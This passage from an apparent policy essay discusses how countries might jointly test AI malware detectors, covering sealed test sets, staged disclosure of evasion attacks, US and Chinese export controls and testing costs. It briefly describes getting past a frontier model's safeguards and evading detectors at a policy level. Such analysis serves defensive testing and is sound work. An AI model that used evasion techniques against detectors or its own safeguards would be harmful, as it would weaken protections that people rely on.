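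This secrecy caused problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument applies at least as strongly to research on malware detectors, because criminals can buy the detectors and practise on them.

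### Sealed files, visiting testers and delayed publication

One answer is to keep the test set secret, as Kaur proposed, and give the vendor only a score. The vendor then learns little from each result. The number of files caught out of 300 can take 301 values, so a score carries at most about 8 bits of information, while a list of which files got through could carry up to 300 bits. A vendor allowed to submit only a few versions a year couldn't reconstruct much of the set.

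The sealed files might also leak to the vendor the first time a laboratory used them, because many commercial detectors send suspicious files to the vendor's servers for closer analysis. Disconnecting the detector from those servers would prevent this, but would also disable part of the protection that customers pay for.

Testers could instead work on the vendor's premises with a complete copy of the product, including those servers, isolated from the rest of the company. The vendor would not have to hand its model to a foreign laboratory. The nearest precedent is government testing of frontier models. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, after a dispute with Washington in June, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its models before release so that they could look for weaknesses. However, visiting testers would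 have to check that the product on site was the one on sale. They would also have to bring their attacks into a building that the vendor controls, which could expose the attacks in a way that a sealed set would not. Protecting both the attacks and the model would probably require a site that neither the vendor nor the laboratory runs.

Under staged disclosure, the laboratory would tell the vendor first, then the cyber agencies of participating countries, and finally the public. OpenAI staged the release of a whole model in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. A testing scheme would need a fixed deadline, because otherwise a vendor could leave a flaw unrepaired indefinitely without customers knowing. Since some flaws in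 AI detectors have no good fix, the laboratory should publish the score by the deadline, but not necessarily the attack.

Not every attack needs this treatment. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Laboratories could likewise publish attacks on research detectors at once and hold back those that work on products.

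A country that receives only a score also has to decide whether to believe it. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog, explains that a complete attack on a cryptographic scheme is easy to check because its inventors can share code that anyone can run. An attack that only speeds up code-breaking is harder to check, and may need a computer-checked proof as well as experts to confirm that the proof concerns the right claim.

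Evading a malware detector is one of the easy cases for checking a claim without revealing the method. Suppose a German laboratory reports that it can evade a detector. A Kenyan laboratory could send it a new malicious file and test the altered version that comes back. If the detector passes that version and the malware still works, the German laboratory has demonstrated its claim, and the Kenyan laboratory has seen one example without learning the general method. After a hundred examples, the Kenyan laboratory could probably work out the method.

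### The two leading countries restrict what they share

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. Late in June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced the return of Fable worldwide. American defenders therefore regained access before foreign ones did.

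The US government feared that hostile users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique for doing this as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its account is right, the ability that worried the government also made the model useful for defence.

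The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, an effort that took thousands of hours in total. The tests didn't settle the dispute because nobody had agreed what result would justify withdrawing a model. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) described a wider concern that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. A vendor of security agents that followed the dispute might hesitate to invite foreign testers, since one reported flaw could suddenly close its export market.

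An agreed severity scale would reduce that risk. Anthropic announced in its account of Fable's return that it had started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that developers and governments could judge jailbreaks in the same way. That scale is for attacks on a model's safeguards, so malware detectors would need a different one.

The US has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, as Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports. On 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such rentals supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The controls would have little direct effect on a test for malware detectors, because most detectors are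 small models that run on ordinary computers. The effect would be larger if laboratories used powerful AI agents to search for new ways to evade detectors.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, exporters could not sell technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would need a licence to sell technology that uses AI to find software flaws. Laboratories need tools that mutate malicious code to test detectors, so a Chinese laboratory might be unable to share its tools with a partner abroad.

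Technology exported for work on international standards would get an automatic licence, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. That presumably wouldn't cover banned technology, which can't be licensed. Chinese experts could therefore help write a test method, but any banned tools needed to carry it out would stay in China. The controls are still a draft, but exporters have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

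The draft could also limit how deeply foreigners test a Chinese product. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, installing a covered model overseas would count as an export, but answering queries from abroad would not. If a security agent ran on a large unpublished Chinese model, a foreign laboratory might only be able to query it, while a Chinese laboratory could study a full copy. The export rules would therefore lead the two laboratories to use different threat models and get different results.

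American vendors have a similar worry about queries. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of copying American models by harvesting their output. Beijing called the accusation groundless. A robustness test can look much like harvesting, because a laboratory allowed 500 queries for each of 300 files could send the product 150,000 inputs and record every answer.

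President Trump has ruled out sharing America's lead in AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after his September summit with Xi Jinping, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about AI in general, and he and Xi agreed at the summit to set up a channel for incidents, so his refusal may not cover a common way of reporting test results.

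### Does the logic of weapons apply to defensive tools?

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on military AI, but only 35 signed its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. Its 20 non-binding principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and robust testing, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial. The United States had endorsed a more modest document at an earlier summit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be bound by them if their adversaries aren't.

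The dilemma depends on how each country ranks the possible outcomes. The points below show how good each outcome is for one country, "us". They are invented, and only their order matters.

| Who cooperates | Limiting a weapon | Using a shared test method |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rival | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Only us | 0 | 0 |

With the weapon, refusing is better for us whatever the rival does. We get 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it refuses. The rival reasons the same way, so both refuse and get 1, though both could have had 3 by cooperating. With the test method, we gain nothing by staying out if the rival joins, so each side needs only enough confidence that the other will join.

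Defensive tools don't always fit the right-hand column. A government that shares a working evasion technique with a rival gives up a way into that rival's systems, so sharing attacks resembles limiting a weapon, even though the product under test is defensive. Security agents that find software flaws raise a similar problem, as the dispute over Fable showed. The argument that cooperation is easy is strongest for malware detectors, which can't break into anything, and for the parts of a test that don't reveal how to evade a detector.

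Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has defended the US-China incident channel on similar grounds, telling Lim and Kok's newspaper that it rests on shared vulnerabilities and doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted whether the two sides would use it effectively. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A test method is less vulnerable to this problem because laboratories would use it in calm periods and wouldn't need anyone to answer a call.

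Competing companies have also called for joint defence. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter asking for "collective action" against AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Signing a letter takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that they would let laboratories chosen by their competitors attack their products.

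### Standards take years and models take months

The signatories thought that organisations had only months to prepare. A Five Eyes statement in June had also warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. It also urged leaders to be confident that their controls would work during a real incident. A robustness test is one of the few ways to check this beforehand.

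AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which gives a rough idea of how much could change while a committee works.

| Time that passes | Example | Growth in task length at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A quarterly update of the attacks in a test | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | AMTSO's review of its rules | 2.4 times |
| 10 months | ETSI's AI security standard | 4.4 times |
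| 4 years | ISO/IEC 27090 | More than 1,000 times |

The last figure is unreliable as a forecast, since few trends hold for four years. The estimate also measures how well AI breaks into systems, not how well it disguises malware. But a set of attacks chosen at the start of a four-year process would still be out of date by the end.

The usual answer is to divide the work as suggested for ISO, keeping the method stable and updating the attacks frequently. A small group of laboratories could add new attacks every few months without a vote by national delegations. Each result would then include both the method and the set of attacks, for example "85% of altered malware caught, method 1, attacks of spring 2027".

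This arrangement avoids a problem with encryption standards. A cryptographic standard specifies the mechanism itself, which manufacturers build into devices worldwide, so a flaw in the mathematics forces everyone to replace it. Britain's timetable for moving to newer encryption runs until 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, and the government left it unchanged after the December discovery. A test method doesn't prescribe how a detector works, so when somebody finds a new evasion, the laboratories can add it to the collection and vendors can send customers a retrained model.

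The method would also become outdated, though more slowly. A limit of 500 queries might seem high enough until AI agents made it easy to send 50,000. Raising the limit would prevent comparisons with earlier results, so laboratories would have to run both versions of the test for a while.

### Who can afford it?

Suppose, for illustration, that a full test costs $100,000. A vendor with $2 million in annual sales would spend 5% of them on one test. If thirty countries each required their own, the vendor would owe $3 million, more than its annual sales. A vendor with $1 billion in sales would pay 0.3% and might welcome the rule, because it would remove smaller competitors. If all thirty countries accepted one report, the small vendor's cost would fall back to 5% of sales, which is still a lot to pay every year. Fees that rise with sales would help, as would requiring a cheap automated test for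 every product and a full test only for products that protect critical services.

Buyers also have little money to spare. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, warns in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses, and calls for urgent investment. A hospital with a small budget should probably fix those weaknesses before paying for tests of its detector. That is a reason to charge vendors or governments for the tests, although vendors would pass on some of the cost.

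Britain's offer of AISI's expertise, like the UN's training centres and proposed fund, is meant to build general AI skills. China's commerce ministry also promises easier technology exports for capacity-building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these is an offer to pay for testing detectors. The British and Chinese offers could also lead recipients to rely on different countries. American buyers might ignore reports from a laboratory built around Chinese tools, and a country that relied on American models could lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June.

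A country without a laboratory could start by accepting foreign reports, as Bangladesh and Cyprus do for other security products under Common Criteria. It could also supply test data in its own language, which the large laboratories lack. One model used as a phishing filter, for example, raised far more false alarms in Bangla than in English. Researchers in Dhaka could collect ordinary Bangla emails for a common test far more easily than researchers in London, and would need neither malware nor expensive equipment.

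### What a narrow agreement could avoid

The narrowest useful agreement would cover only how laboratories state a threat model, count successful attacks and report the results. The obstacles below are listed from those such an agreement could most easily avoid to those it could least easily avoid.

1. **Pace.** The agreement would contain no attacks, so new ones would not make it obsolete. Only the threat model would need occasional revision.
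2. **Secrecy.** Laboratories would publish figures and keep their files. Foreign buyers would have to trust those figures or ask for a demonstration, and two laboratories with different secret files would still get somewhat different results.
3. **Rivalry.** Washington and Beijing could each adopt the format without signing anything together, and neither would give up an attack. They would still distrust each other's reports, and export controls could still prevent a laboratory from getting a full copy of a foreign product.
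4. **Cost and capacity.** A free, published method would save each country from inventing its own, but it would not train a tester or pay for a test. The saving from testing once instead of thirty times comes only when countries accept one another's reports, which the narrow agreement would not require.

Money is therefore the obstacle that needs a separate decision. Donors could pay an existing laboratory to test the detectors most common in poorer countries and publish the scores. This would help those countries' ministries years before they had their own laboratories.
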